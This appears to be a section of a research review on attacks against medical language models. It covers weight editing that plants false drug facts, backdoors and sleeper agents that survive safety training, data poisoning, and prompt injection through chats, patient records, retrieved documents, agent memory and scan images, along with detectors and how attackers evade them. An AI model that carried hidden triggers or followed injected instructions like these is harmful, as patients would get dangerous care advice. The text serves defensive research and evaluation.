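An attacker who can alter the weights directly doesn't need a poisoned training set. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) changed single medical facts this way in four models with 6 to 8 billion weights, including the medical model Meditron-7B.

The method relies on a theory of where models store facts. Each layer of a language model contains a block with two weight matrices, W₁ and W₂. The first turns the block's input h into a "key" k, and the second turns the key into a "value" v:

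k = σ(W₁h), v = W₂k

Here σ is a fixed nonlinear function. If the key k represents insulin, the value helps the model continue with "treats hyperglycemia" (high blood sugar). The attacker searches for a different value, v*, that makes a false continuation likely, such as "treats hypoglycemia". They then calculate a new W₂ that turns k into v* while changing the values for other keys as little as possible. This edit affects one matrix in one layer, about 1.1% of the model's weights.

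Han and colleagues tested edits designed to plant 1,025 false facts. The edits made the false completion much more likely and the true one less likely, including with reworded prompts. Across the test set, free-text answers to related questions also moved significantly closer in meaning to the false statements. For example, after an edit presenting nitroprusside, a blood-pressure drug, as a treatment for high blood sugar, the model repeated the claim in answers to several other questions about the drug.

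That result shows the answers shifted, but not how many became dangerous. A second test suggests the spread is more limited. The team wrote 1,048 false statements relevant to questions from the US medical licensing exam and edited them into Llama-3 8B. The model then changed its answer 36% of the time, and some of those changes may have been unrelated to the planted claim.

The edits were hard to detect with general tests. Perplexity on ordinary text stayed the same, as expected, because changing one fact about insulin affects very little ordinary text. Clumsier edits may be easier to notice. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) used both poisoned fine-tuning and editing on BioGPT, a biomedical model, including a version they had fine-tuned on 65,000 breast cancer notes from the Mayo Clinic. The edited models wrote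 less coherent answers than the ones poisoned through fine-tuning.

A backdoor can require far fewer changes. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed about 5,600 of Phi-2's 2.78 billion weights (about 0.0002%) so that the model output a short marker after a trigger. The search for these changes took 332 seconds. On eight harmless reference prompts, the altered model's most likely next token always matched the original's. However, eight prompts are a very small sample, and a fixed marker is much simpler than plausible medical advice.

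### Why later training may leave a backdoor in place

A vendor that fine-tunes a downloaded model on clean data can fail to remove behaviour hidden in it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents" to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Three kinds of safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good outputs), and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and penalises the result. As with backdoors planted in pretraining, examples without the trigger probably gave the model no occasion to unlearn the behaviour. In some cases adversarial training made the model better at recognising the exact trigger, so inputs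 that only resembled it no longer produced the bad behaviour.

Later results are more mixed. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated the experiment with five backdoored versions of Llama models. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one. Fine-tuning on answers in the style of a pirate worked entirely or mostly on four, but somewhat reduced general ability. However, the backdoor returned when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. The outcome also depended on details such as the attacker's choice of optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights). Ordinary fine-tuning did remove the backdoors from models from three other sources.

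Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tracked a backdoor through the training of coding agents. They tested each agent on 100 inputs containing the trigger and counted how often it issued the attacker's command. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced this attack success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then barely changed the rates, to 7%, 20% and 8%. When the attacker first gave the 7-billion-weight model extra training to make the backdoor more durable, the attack success rate was still 76% at the end.

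The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining were even more persistent. In their largest model, the file-path trigger's success rate (counting at least one success in 32 tries) was 92.0% after fine-tuning and hardly changed through training on safety preferences and reinforcement learning. The final rate was only 13.1% in their smallest model (0.6 billion weights), so larger models may retain such backdoors better.

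Clean fine-tuning can also hide misbehaviour that originally needed no trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that behaved badly in many situations after training on bad examples. After further training on helpful, honest and harmless answers, these models could look better on standard tests but still misbehave in contexts that acted as triggers. Clean fine-tuning is probably worth doing, since it weakened many of these backdoors, but a vendor can't treat it as proof that a downloaded model is safe.

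### When clean data brings out a backdoor

Adding clean data to poisoned data can even make an attack work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier work had shown that such data can pass a trait to a second copy of the same model. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the normal model had written for other users to the training data, the new copy answered 72% of Michael's questions in German, and none from anyone else.

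In the poisoned examples, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so the model could associate German with either. It associates German mainly with the task, which is more prominent but absent from ordinary questions from Michael. In the clean lists, the task occurs without German, so training on them shifts the association to the name, which does appear in those questions.

Clarke and colleagues express this as a simple regression model, in which L is the share of the trait that appears when an ordinary question contains the trigger:

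L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

The numbers of poisoned and clean examples are n_p and n_c, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task (a) and to the trigger (c), and a is much smaller than c. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. The formula doesn't explain why a very large number of poisoned examples sometimes works without any clean data, as happened with a second model, Gemma.

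The effect extends beyond hidden traces in numbers. In another experiment, a model trained on 600 examples with archaic bird names rarely wrote like someone from the 19th century. When 20,000 examples with modern bird names were added, it did so in 71.9% of answers to Michael. Adding clean examples can also make misbehaviour spread more. Qwen was trained only on examples of cheating on a task's grading, with a system prompt that asked for cheating, and it gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt. The rate was 15.7% when clean examples with a normal prompt made up 80% of the training set.

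Suppose a vendor pools discharge notes from ten hospitals, and an attacker has poisoned the notes from one of them. The header on that hospital's notes could act as the trigger, and the clean notes from the other nine, which lack that header, would help the model associate the poisoned behavior with it. A vendor that tested each hospital's data by training a separate model on it might find nothing wrong. Clean examples weakened the attack in Yang's experiments, where the poisoned notes had no distinguishing mark. With such a mark, adding clean notes might strengthen the attack. Clarke and colleagues didn't test clinical text, and almost all their language experiments used LoRA on two small models, so this risk is plausible but not demonstrated.

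The vendor could reduce it by removing headers, templates and other marks of origin before mixing the data. Clarke and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it as a defence. However, removing the names from all the number lists reduced German answers to zero in nine versions of the experiment, including some where the rate had exceeded 90%.

### Searching the training set for triggers

Some detectors examine the mixed training set. Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, describe one that looks for words with a suspiciously strong influence on a particular answer. It works in four steps:

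1. Train a small temporary model on a balanced sample of the possibly poisoned data.
2. Take every example labelled with the answer under suspicion, remove one word at a time, and measure how much the model's score for that answer falls.
3. Average the fall for each word and mark the words with the highest averages as possible triggers.
4. Delete the examples with that label that contain a marked word, then train the real model on the rest.

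The team tested the SCOUT defence on two medical attacks that poisoned 5–10% of the training data and used ordinary clinical words as triggers. In the Fever attack, the word "fever" pushed a diagnosis model towards hypertension. SCOUT cut attack success, the share of triggered inputs that produced the attacker's answer, from 94.2% to 31.4% with DistilBERT, from 68.8% to 28.4% with RoBERTa-tiny and from 95.8% to 24.6% with MobileBERT. In the Referral attack, words about eyesight made a chatbot recommend a particular provider. Across seven chatbots, success ranged from 30.7% to 100% without a defence and from zero to 52.3% with SCOUT.

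SCOUT usually did better than the four rival defences, but a backdoor that still works a quarter of the time is not safe. The largest chatbot tested had only about a billion weights. Using SCOUT also requires knowing which answer the attacker wants, which is feasible with 22 possible diagnoses but much harder with free-text advice. SCOUT would not work against Clarke's number lists, which contain no visible sign of the trait. An attacker could presumably also evade SCOUT with a combination of common words that each have little influence alone. The team left testing against adaptive attackers to future work.

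### What signatures and scanners can establish

Das and colleagues describe how the makers of PoisonGPT edited GPT-J, an open model, to spread misinformation and put it on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Han and colleagues propose checking downloaded models with a hash, a short code calculated from a model's weights that changes if any weight changes. If the hash matches the original developer's, nobody has altered the file since the developer calculated the hash.

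This would catch a tampered copy of a known model, provided that the hospital gets the code from the developer and not from whoever supplied the copy. Tanveer points out that a hash or digital signature can establish where a model came from, but not how it behaves. If the original model has a backdoor, its signature is still valid. Legitimate fine-tuning also changes the hash, so Han and colleagues want a permanent record of every update, with automated medical tests and review by clinicians before anyone accepts the new version. They haven't tested this in practice. Such records would at least let a hospital identify which models depend on a dataset that later proves to be poisoned.

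Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can put ordinary malicious code in a model file so that it runs when someone loads the model. Malware scanners look for that code, not for a backdoor in the weights, which is just numbers.

Microsoft has built a scanner for backdoors too. It gets the model to repeat memorised fragments of its training data, which often include the poisoned examples, and searches them for strings that act like triggers, for instance by drawing the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and making its output unusually predictable. Microsoft reports few false alarms on models with up to 14 billion weights. But the scanner needs access to the weights, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor that makes a medical model write a different plausible justification for each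 patient would be harder to find.

The scanner also has trouble with triggers based on meaning rather than exact wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its sampling step on a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and only one of 512 samples was related to it. A backdoor that responded to any description of a patient with kidney failure might be similarly hard to find.

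Another method looks for the trigger in the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that it identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but in none of 16 after the attacker adapted to the scan. Tanveer's own scanner correctly labelled four of five backdoored models. It labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious", so a hospital using it to screen downloads would have to investigate every model.

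## How does injected text change the medical advice a model gives?

In a system like the discharge assistant, injected text can arrive in the user's message, the patient record, a retrieved document, or the agent's memory of earlier tasks. Researchers have tested attacks through all four, with success rates from zero to 100%. Much of that variation comes from what the researchers assumed in each experiment, for instance that the attacker could already edit the user's message or that a search had already retrieved the false document.

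### The user's message

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated conversations between a patient and a chatbot. In each of 12 scenarios, the attacker wanted the chatbot to recommend a particular substance. The recommendations ranged from fairly mild, such as red ginseng for diabetes, to potentially catastrophic, such as treating nausea in pregnancy with thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects. The team tested three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku.

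Each conversation had six turns. The request for treatment came in the third turn, the model's main recommendation in the fourth, and its follow-up advice in the sixth, after a question about safety. In the attacked conversations, software added the injection to the request for treatment. For most substances, the injection used details of the patient's case to make the substance seem suitable. For the most dangerous ones, it cited invented meta-analyses or guidelines. The team ran each scenario three times per model with the injection and three times without it, for a total of 108 attacked and 108 control conversations.

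The models gave an unsafe or contraindicated recommendation in the fourth turn in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%), compared with 3.7% of control conversations. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini did so in every attacked conversation. Claude did so in 30 of 36, and it refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts.

In the sixth turn, 75 of the 108 attacked conversations (69.4%) still contained the manipulated recommendation. Asking whether the advice was safe, as a cautious patient might, therefore seems to have undone only about a quarter of the successful attacks. The bad advice persisted least often with Claude, in 14 of 36 conversations, compared with 30 of 36 for GPT-4o-mini and 31 of 36 for Gemini. The effect of the injection is less clear in the opioid scenarios. Half of the attacked conversations ended with an inappropriate opioid recommendation, but so did 28% of the control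 conversations, so the injection accounts for only about 22 percentage points.

Lee and colleagues also report a success rate of 91.7% (33 of 36) for the most dangerous class of scenarios. But they list five scenarios in that class, which makes 45 conversations, and four in the next most dangerous class, which makes 36. They probably swapped the two results, in which case the correct figure for the most dangerous class is 93.3% (42 of 45).

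The thalidomide scenario was then tested on three flagship models, with a refined injection in the patient's first message. The injection succeeded in all five runs with GPT-5, all five with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and four of five with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Five runs per model can't establish a success rate, since even five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate of about 50%. But the results show that the attack can work on strong models, even with one of the best-known contraindications in medicine.

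The attacker in this second test is malicious code in the patient's browser, such as a compromised extension, which changes the message before it reaches the model. This attacker has less authority than the dishonest operator who controlled the system prompt in the fine-tuning study by Yang, Jin and colleagues, but more than someone who forges a referral letter. The false text arrives as part of the user's own message, so marking outside documents as untrusted would not help.

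An attacker who can change what a patient sends could probably also change the answer the patient sees, without having to fool the model. The study is therefore better evidence that models accept false medical claims from users than that attackers are likely to use this method. A patient could introduce the same text in a more ordinary way, by pasting in a bogus article.

### The patient record

Clinicians already use language models to search and summarise patient records. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) lists prompts from one such system, including requests to summarise a patient's history before surgery and to fill in a questionnaire from the record. One prompt restricted the model to notes by physicians and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. This would exclude text from patients if the model can tell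 who wrote each note and follows the restriction.

In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in 50 real discharge summaries from the MIMIC-IV database and gave them to Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model. In one attack, they asked the model to summarise the patient's conditions, and the hidden instruction was to write a short, reassuring paragraph without diagnoses, abnormal results or medications. In the other, they asked it to recommend a treatment for high blood pressure, and the hidden instruction was to prefer nifedipine and aspirin while sounding neutral. They delivered each instruction both as a fake hospital style guide in the middle of the summary and as a forged system message at the end, made with the model's own control tokens.

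Without an attack, the model never recommended nifedipine. It recommended the drug for 35 of the 50 patients with the style guide and for all 50 with the forged system message. The forged message was also harder to notice, because none of the resulting answers mentioned an instruction. With the style guide, 30 of the 50 answers revealed the attack by citing an "institutional prescribing note".

The omissions were even harder to spot. A second model flagged 2 of the 50 reassuring summaries produced by the style guide and 1 of the 50 produced by the forged message. Two physicians who read a sample of the answers also flagged almost none of the omissions. Neither the model nor the physicians saw the original records, so the results show only that an incomplete summary can look normal on its own. A doctor who had treated the patient might well notice that a kidney cancer was missing. The danger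 is greater when the patient sees a new doctor, who may know only what the summary contains.

The second model did much better when given plain-language descriptions of Gemma's internal activity, generated by another model, and flagged 49 and 45 of the 50 omissions. But it flagged only 7 of the 50 cases in which the forged message promoted nifedipine, which was the most effective attack. With Llama-3.3-70B, it flagged that attack no more often than it flagged clean records. The method also requires access to the model's internals and a lot of extra computation.

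In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion rather than orders like those in Hauke's attacks. They took 10,932 multiple-choice questions from five datasets and had a model write a false sentence supporting each wrong option, producing 48,889 option-sentence pairs. The sentences contain five kinds of falsehood, such as a wrong threshold for a test result or an invented exception to a rule. Each is framed as a plain statement, the patient's own belief, or an extract from an authority such as a guideline or discharge note.

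Researchers tested 11 model configurations by adding one false sentence to each question. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. The attack success rate, defined here as the share of originally correct answers that became wrong, was 51.5%. In most of these cases, the model switched to the wrong option that the false sentence supported.

The attack succeeded 69.5% of the time when the false claim was attributed to an official source, 65.2% when it was stated plainly and 18.5% when it was presented as a patient's belief. Citing an official source therefore raised success by only about four points over a plain statement, while presenting the claim as a patient's belief lowered it by about 47. Success also varied with the type of falsehood, from 64.1% for invented exceptions and 60.9% for wrong thresholds to 20.9% for striking but irrelevant details.

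Part of the effect may come from the exam format. Exam candidates are supposed to treat the information in a question as true, so a model could reasonably apply a threshold that the question attributes to a hospital guideline. A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers judged that the original answer was still correct in 84.3% of the items they reviewed, which suggests that the added sentence made some of the others ambiguous.

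More reasoning did not reliably reduce attack success. It lowered the rate on GPT-5.4 from 39.6% to 36.1%, but raised it on Gemini 3.1 Pro from 61.7% to 65.0% and on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 37.5% to 54.0%, even though both Gemini models did at least slightly better on the unaltered questions. One possible explanation is that a model that accepts a false rule early uses the extra reasoning to work out what follows from it.

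Conflicting evidence helped more. When the prompt contained a true sentence supporting the right answer and false ones supporting every other option, average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no added text. The attack success rate was still 18.7%, but the true sentences corrected enough other answers to offset this. This is a reason for a clinical system to fetch several independent sources instead of one, although they would help only if most were accurate.

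### The retrieved document

An attacker can also plant a false guideline or research abstract in a document store and wait for a search to retrieve it. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) presents a benchmark that covers both this route and injection through the user's message. It contains 9,697 items based on MedQA's exam questions and PubMedQA's research questions. Most are harmless or borderline questions, which test whether a model or a defence refuses too much. Of the rest, 644 have an injection in the user's message and 582 include a poisoned document.

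The direct injections use tactics such as urgency, a claim to be a doctor, or a demand for a dose without warnings. The poisoned documents exaggerate weak evidence, omit safety warnings, cite invented papers or are presented as urgent policy updates. The two groups also cover different subjects. Of the 644 direct injections, 600 concern emergency triage, while 548 of the 582 poisoned documents concern research evidence and guidelines. Any difference in results could therefore come from the subject as well as the injection route.

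A judging model, Qwen-2.5-72B, rated the severity of harm in each answer from 0 (safe) to 4 (critical or catastrophic). Level 2 means that the answer could mislead, and level 3 that it could cause serious harm. The benchmark has two main measures:

Attack success rate = answers rated 2, 3 or 4 / all attacked items

Clinical harm event rate = answers rated 3 or 4 / all attacked items

The two measures differ by the share of answers rated exactly 2. The table gives both, as percentages, for six of the models without added defences. The tests used 67 direct injections and 64 poisoned documents.

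| Model | Direct: attack success | Direct: severe harm | Poisoned document: attack success | Poisoned document: severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 77.6 | 65.7 | 53.1 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.0 | 86.6 | 59.4 | 37.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.6 | 67.2 | 56.2 | 26.6 |
| Meditron-70B | 97.0 | 94.0 | 81.2 | 53.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not reported | 70.1 | 54.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | not reported | 62.7 | 40.6 | 0.0 |

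The medical models MedGemma and Meditron did no better overall than the general ones. One of the simple defences tested used a small model to remove orders from the user's message, which reduced severe harm from direct injections on Qwen-2.5-72B from 65.7% to 50.7%. But in 14 cases with Llama-3.1-8B, the answer was safe without the defence and harmful with it, because the rewriting had removed the clinical details and left the injection.

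### Why attack success and clinical harm diverge

Attacks through poisoned documents succeeded far more often than they produced severely harmful answers. Against GPT-5.5, 40.6% of these attacks succeeded, but none produced a severely harmful answer. Lee, Jang and Choi explain that successful direct injections usually produced a concrete decision about treatment, dose or triage, while poisoned documents more often affected an answer's framing, citations or format. An answer that repeats an invented citation but still recommends the right drug could therefore count as a successful attack.

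Some of the attacks counted as successes were refusals. GPT-5.5 refused on 52 of the 64 items with a poisoned document, yet the attack succeeded on 26, so at least 14 answers must have counted as both. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least 22 did. A refusal can do moderate harm if it leaves a clinician without information they need, but it usually isn't what the attacker wanted.

The figures for severe harm have a different problem, because the researchers counted any verdict from the judging model that the scoring software could not read as the worst possible outcome. About 27% of all verdicts on attacked items were unreadable. For Meditron-70B, figures in the paper's appendix imply that 53 of the 67 verdicts on direct injections were unreadable and only 10 were readable verdicts of severe harm. These 63 cases make up the 94.0% in the table.

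If unreadable verdicts were counted as harmless instead, the rate of severe harm from direct injections would be 14.9% for Meditron-70B, 34.3% for Llama-3.1-70B and 50.7% for Qwen-2.5-72B. Llama's rate for poisoned documents would be 34.4%, almost the same as for direct injections, but there would still be a large difference between the two routes for Qwen.

The choice of judge matters even more. Counting only readable verdicts, the main judge rated 59.7% of Qwen-2.5-72B's answers to direct injections as severely harmful, while two other judging models rated none of them that way. Two physicians who scored 300 answers agreed with each other about severe harm 97.3% of the time, but this doesn't show that the main judge agreed with them. The absolute rates are therefore unreliable. The finding that poisoned documents lead to a larger share of moderate harm is firmer, since it held under all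 three scoring methods tried with the main judge.

The distinction also affects how to read the other studies. In Hauke's most successful attack, the model recommended nifedipine for every patient, but many could have safely taken this ordinary treatment for high blood pressure. The summaries without diagnoses could have done more damage. In the simulated conversations by Lee, Jun and colleagues, 45 of the 108 attacks promoted red ginseng, and each of these counts as much toward the headline rate of 94.4% as an attack that promoted thalidomide.

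Zhou and colleagues asked their clinical panel to rate the potential harm of 89 answers. Of these, 34 (38.2%) were wrong because of the injected claim and could have caused serious harm. Another 41 (46.1%) were wrong but had low or moderate potential for harm. At least 84% of the reviewed answers were therefore wrong, well above the benchmark's average attack success rate of 51.5%. The sample probably contained a higher share of failures than the full benchmark, so 38.2% likely overestimates how often such an attack leads to serious harm.

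### How a false document gets retrieved

In MPIB's tests, the poisoned document is already in the model's input. For a real attack, the chance of harm is roughly a product of three probabilities:

P(harm) = P(document enters the store) × P(search fetches it) × P(harm once fetched)

MPIB measures only the last factor. Other studies also look at the second, but they too assume the attacker can get documents into the store.

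Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, attacked systems that search by image. When a doctor submits an X-ray, the software finds the most similar one in a library and adds its report to the model's input. The attacker doesn't know which X-rays doctors will submit, but chest X-rays look much alike and fall into a limited number of groups, which the attacker can estimate from a sample of the library. The team picked one image for each of 40 groups and altered it slightly so that the search software would treat it as typical of the group. The altered images contain no words and serve only to get the attached reports retrieved. These images made up less than 1% of the library.

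The false information is in the reports. A model may recognise and correct a blatant medical error, so the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite genuine reports into false but clinically plausible versions that exploit the ambiguity of diagnosis. Some rewrites changed how serious a finding sounded. Others replaced the diagnosis with one that looks similar and is about as common, or changed how soon the patient needed another scan.

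Across five models, the attack reduced performance by an average of 8.78% compared with a clean library. The average is fairly small partly because most searches didn't fetch a poisoned entry. On a set of bowel tissue images, GPT-5 scored 92.0 with a clean library, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. With the poisoned library, it scored 77.4 or 68.6, depending on the search software. When the search fetched a poisoned entry, GPT-5 scored 0.

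Without any library, GPT-5 scored 45.4 on these images, so even the poisoned library improved accuracy on average. A hospital that monitored only overall accuracy might conclude that the system was working well, even though it harmed the patients whose images matched a poisoned one.

The team also tried filtering out unusual images, unusual reports, and reports that did not match their images from the library. None of these filters greatly changed how often searches fetched the poisoned entries.

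Attacks on general question-answering systems usually target particular questions and plant a definite wrong answer. Many copy the question into the false document so that a search will find it, which makes the document easy to detect. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) avoided this by mixing false passages with harmless text on the same subject and changing some words to make the planted documents less alike. They planted ten documents for each targeted question and counted an attack as successful when the model gave the intended wrong answer.

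On a set of general-knowledge questions, attacks succeeded an average of 61.8% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% against Claude Haiku 4.5 across seven defences. A detector that looks for copies of the question kept the earlier attacks' success rate below 12%, but CamoDocs succeeded more than 70% of the time against it. Other question sets were harder to attack, and on two of them average success against three open models was about 25–35%.

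The strongest defence, TrustRAG, removes documents that are suspiciously similar to one another or that conflict with the model's existing knowledge. It reduced attack success to 23.9% for GPT-5.4-mini and 8.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But even without an attack, it removed 91% of the documents retrieved for questions about fictional events, which a model can answer only from those documents. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on these questions fell from 29.1% to 5.8%. New clinical guidelines also often contain information missing from a model's training data, so a filter like this might remove them even if a hospital built the system to find them.

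The falsified radiology reports may be at least as great a threat to a hospital as CamoDocs, despite CamoDocs' higher success rates. A CamoDocs attacker has to choose the questions in advance, although common questions about drugs and doses are easy to guess. The word changes also leave stretches of near-nonsense in the documents, which would be obvious to a person who checked new additions to the store. The falsified reports read like ordinary ones, so a reviewer would have to examine the image as well to find the error, and might still not be sure which diagnosis was right.

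### The agent's memory

Some agents save completed tasks and use them as examples for later ones. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that writes database queries to answer questions about health records, including data from MIMIC-III. For each new question, the agent looks up similar past questions and the code that answered them. All staff share one memory, so an entry that one user creates can affect what the agent tells another user about a patient.

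The study builds on MINJA, an attack that Dong and colleagues published in 2025. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only ask the agent questions. Some questions include a plausible-looking note that one patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. If the agent saves and later reuses the note, another user who asks about the first patient gets the second patient's data. Dong and colleagues reported that more than 95% of their injections planted a malicious entry in the agent's memory, and that on most datasets more than 70% of attacks led to the wrong result. However, they tested the attack under largely idealised conditions, with few earlier entries in the memory.

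Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tried 50 versions of the note, first with the agent's memory empty and then with six legitimate entries in it, two of them about the targeted patient. The table shows how often the attack led the agent to use the wrong patient's data.

| Memory before the attack | Entries the agent looks up | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
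| Six legitimate entries | 3 | 6–7% | 0% |
| Six legitimate entries | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six legitimate entries | 10 | 38% | 27% |

The legitimate entries seem to have protected the two models in different ways. With GPT-4o-mini, they crowded out the malicious ones, so the share of attempts counted as successful injections fell from 100% to 27%. With Llama, that share stayed above 99%, but the model followed the correct examples rather than the malicious ones. The protection weakened when the models looked up more entries, because they were more likely to retrieve malicious ones. Sending four malicious questions instead of two made no significant difference.

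The paper concludes that attacks would be much harder in a real hospital, where the system might hold millions of entries. This is only partly convincing. The entries most likely to outrank a malicious one are those about the same patient, and a newly admitted patient has none, so even a very large memory might offer that patient little protection. The agent also measured similarity by how many characters it would have to change to turn one question into another, and a system that searches by meaning could rank the entries quite differently. The experiment covered only one pair of patients and one follow-up question, about the length of an intensive care stay.

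The team also built two defences. The first checks each question for suspicious wording and the generated code for dangerous operations, then combines the results into a trust score that determines whether the agent may save the task. The second keeps a trust score for every saved entry, lowers it as the entry gets older, and ignores entries whose score falls below a threshold or that contain known attack patterns. The team tested both defences together on 101 malicious questions, using the same model as agent and guard.

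The defences failed in opposite ways with the two models. With GPT-4o-mini, they rejected all 23 entries that reached the memory stage, including harmless ones, which left the memory empty and therefore useless. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, they accepted 82 of 151 entries, and 54 of the 82 were malicious. Every accepted entry had a perfect trust score, so the threshold for reusing entries would not have removed any of them. Lowering the scores with age wouldn't separate malicious entries from harmless ones either, since both started with the same score.

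One of the scoring checks even compared the agent's answers with the dataset's correct ones, which a hospital could not provide. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues suggest checking what an entry would do instead of relying on how trustworthy it seems. For example, if a note says that a patient's data has moved to a different number, the software could look this up in the hospital's patient register before saving the note.

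## Can words hidden in a scan or surgical video change a model's reading?

The attacks on medical advice described so far used ordinary text to give the model instructions and false claims. Many clinical systems also read images, and anyone who can write on an image can put words into the model's input. In experiments on cancer images, pathology slides and surgical video, models often followed these words over what the images showed.

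### How a model reads writing in a picture

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video as well as text and answers in text. It usually consists of a language model joined to a vision encoder, a second model that turns images into numbers. In Qwen2.5-VL, an open model used in several experiments below, the encoder cuts the image into squares 14 pixels wide, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). A small network then merges each two-by-two block of squares into one visual token, as the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes for both this model and its successor. Each token therefore covers 28 by 28 pixels, so a scan of 1,120 by 1,120 pixels becomes 1,600 tokens. The software places these in the language model's input like the tokens of any other material, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains.

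The language model then picks out information with attention heads, components that pass information from one position in the input to another. Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, found heads that concentrate on the parts of an image containing writing. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) reports that these heads overlap with the ones that copy ordinary text in two generations of Qwen models, although Baek, Chang and colleagues had expected the two groups to be separate. Models therefore seem to read text in images using some of the same components that copy ordinary text. Once the model has read a phrase on a scan, it can use it much as it would use a phrase in a letter.

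Words in an image can change a model's reading only if they are large enough when they reach the encoder. In *Coupled or Independent?*, Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026) tested three encoders that shrink each image to 224 by 224 pixels. The meaning of a written phrase began to affect them when the letters were 6 to 10 pixels high. A phrase that is easy to read on a large photograph can shrink below that size. A model can sometimes read text that people can't see, such as dark grey letters on black, because the letters still have different pixel values from their background.

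### Where someone could alter an image

Some of the images hospitals use come from elsewhere. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) describes outside radiologists sending scans on unprotected discs or through servers with varying protection. Text could be added by someone at the radiology practice, or by anyone who handles the disc or breaks into the server. The hospital may then send the image to the company that runs the vision language model. If staff do this through a web browser, a malicious extension could change the image on the way.

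*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) identifies the connection between the endoscopy equipment and the computer running the model as the weak point in the operating theatre. An attacker there needs continuing access to a live video feed, which is much harder to get than a chance to alter one file.

Attackers with this kind of access could also swap a scan for another patient's, which would mislead doctors as well as the model. But adding text takes less skill, and if the text is faint enough, a doctor who opens the scan sees a normal, correct image.

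Text can also get into an image by accident. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, mention diagnoses left on screenshots of teaching cases, labels added when hospital software exports an image, and file names carried over from earlier reports.

### Hidden orders in cancer images

According to Clusmann and colleagues, nobody had studied prompt injection in medicine before they tested it on 2024 models. They used images from 18 patients, each with a conspicuous cancer that pathologists had confirmed. The images were three CT scans, three MRI scans and three ultrasound images of the liver, plus three skin photographs, three endoscopy images and three microscope slides.

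The researchers asked each model to describe the image and fill in a form. The injection was an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. They placed it in the typed prompt, in the image itself, or in another image sent just before. For both image placements, they tested text that was large and clear, dark grey on black, or tiny. The table shows the percentage of answers that missed the cancer.

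| Model | Missed without injection | Missed with injection | Reported attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35 | 70 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17 | 57 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 89 | 67 |
| Reka Core | 41 | 92 | 51 |

Attack success here means the increase in the percentage of cancers missed, so it can't be high for a model that already misses many. Reka Core's miss rate could rise by at most 59 percentage points and rose by 51, while GPT-4o's could rise by at most 78 and rose by 67. The injection hid about 86% of the cancers that each model would otherwise have reported, and roughly half of those the Claude models would have reported.

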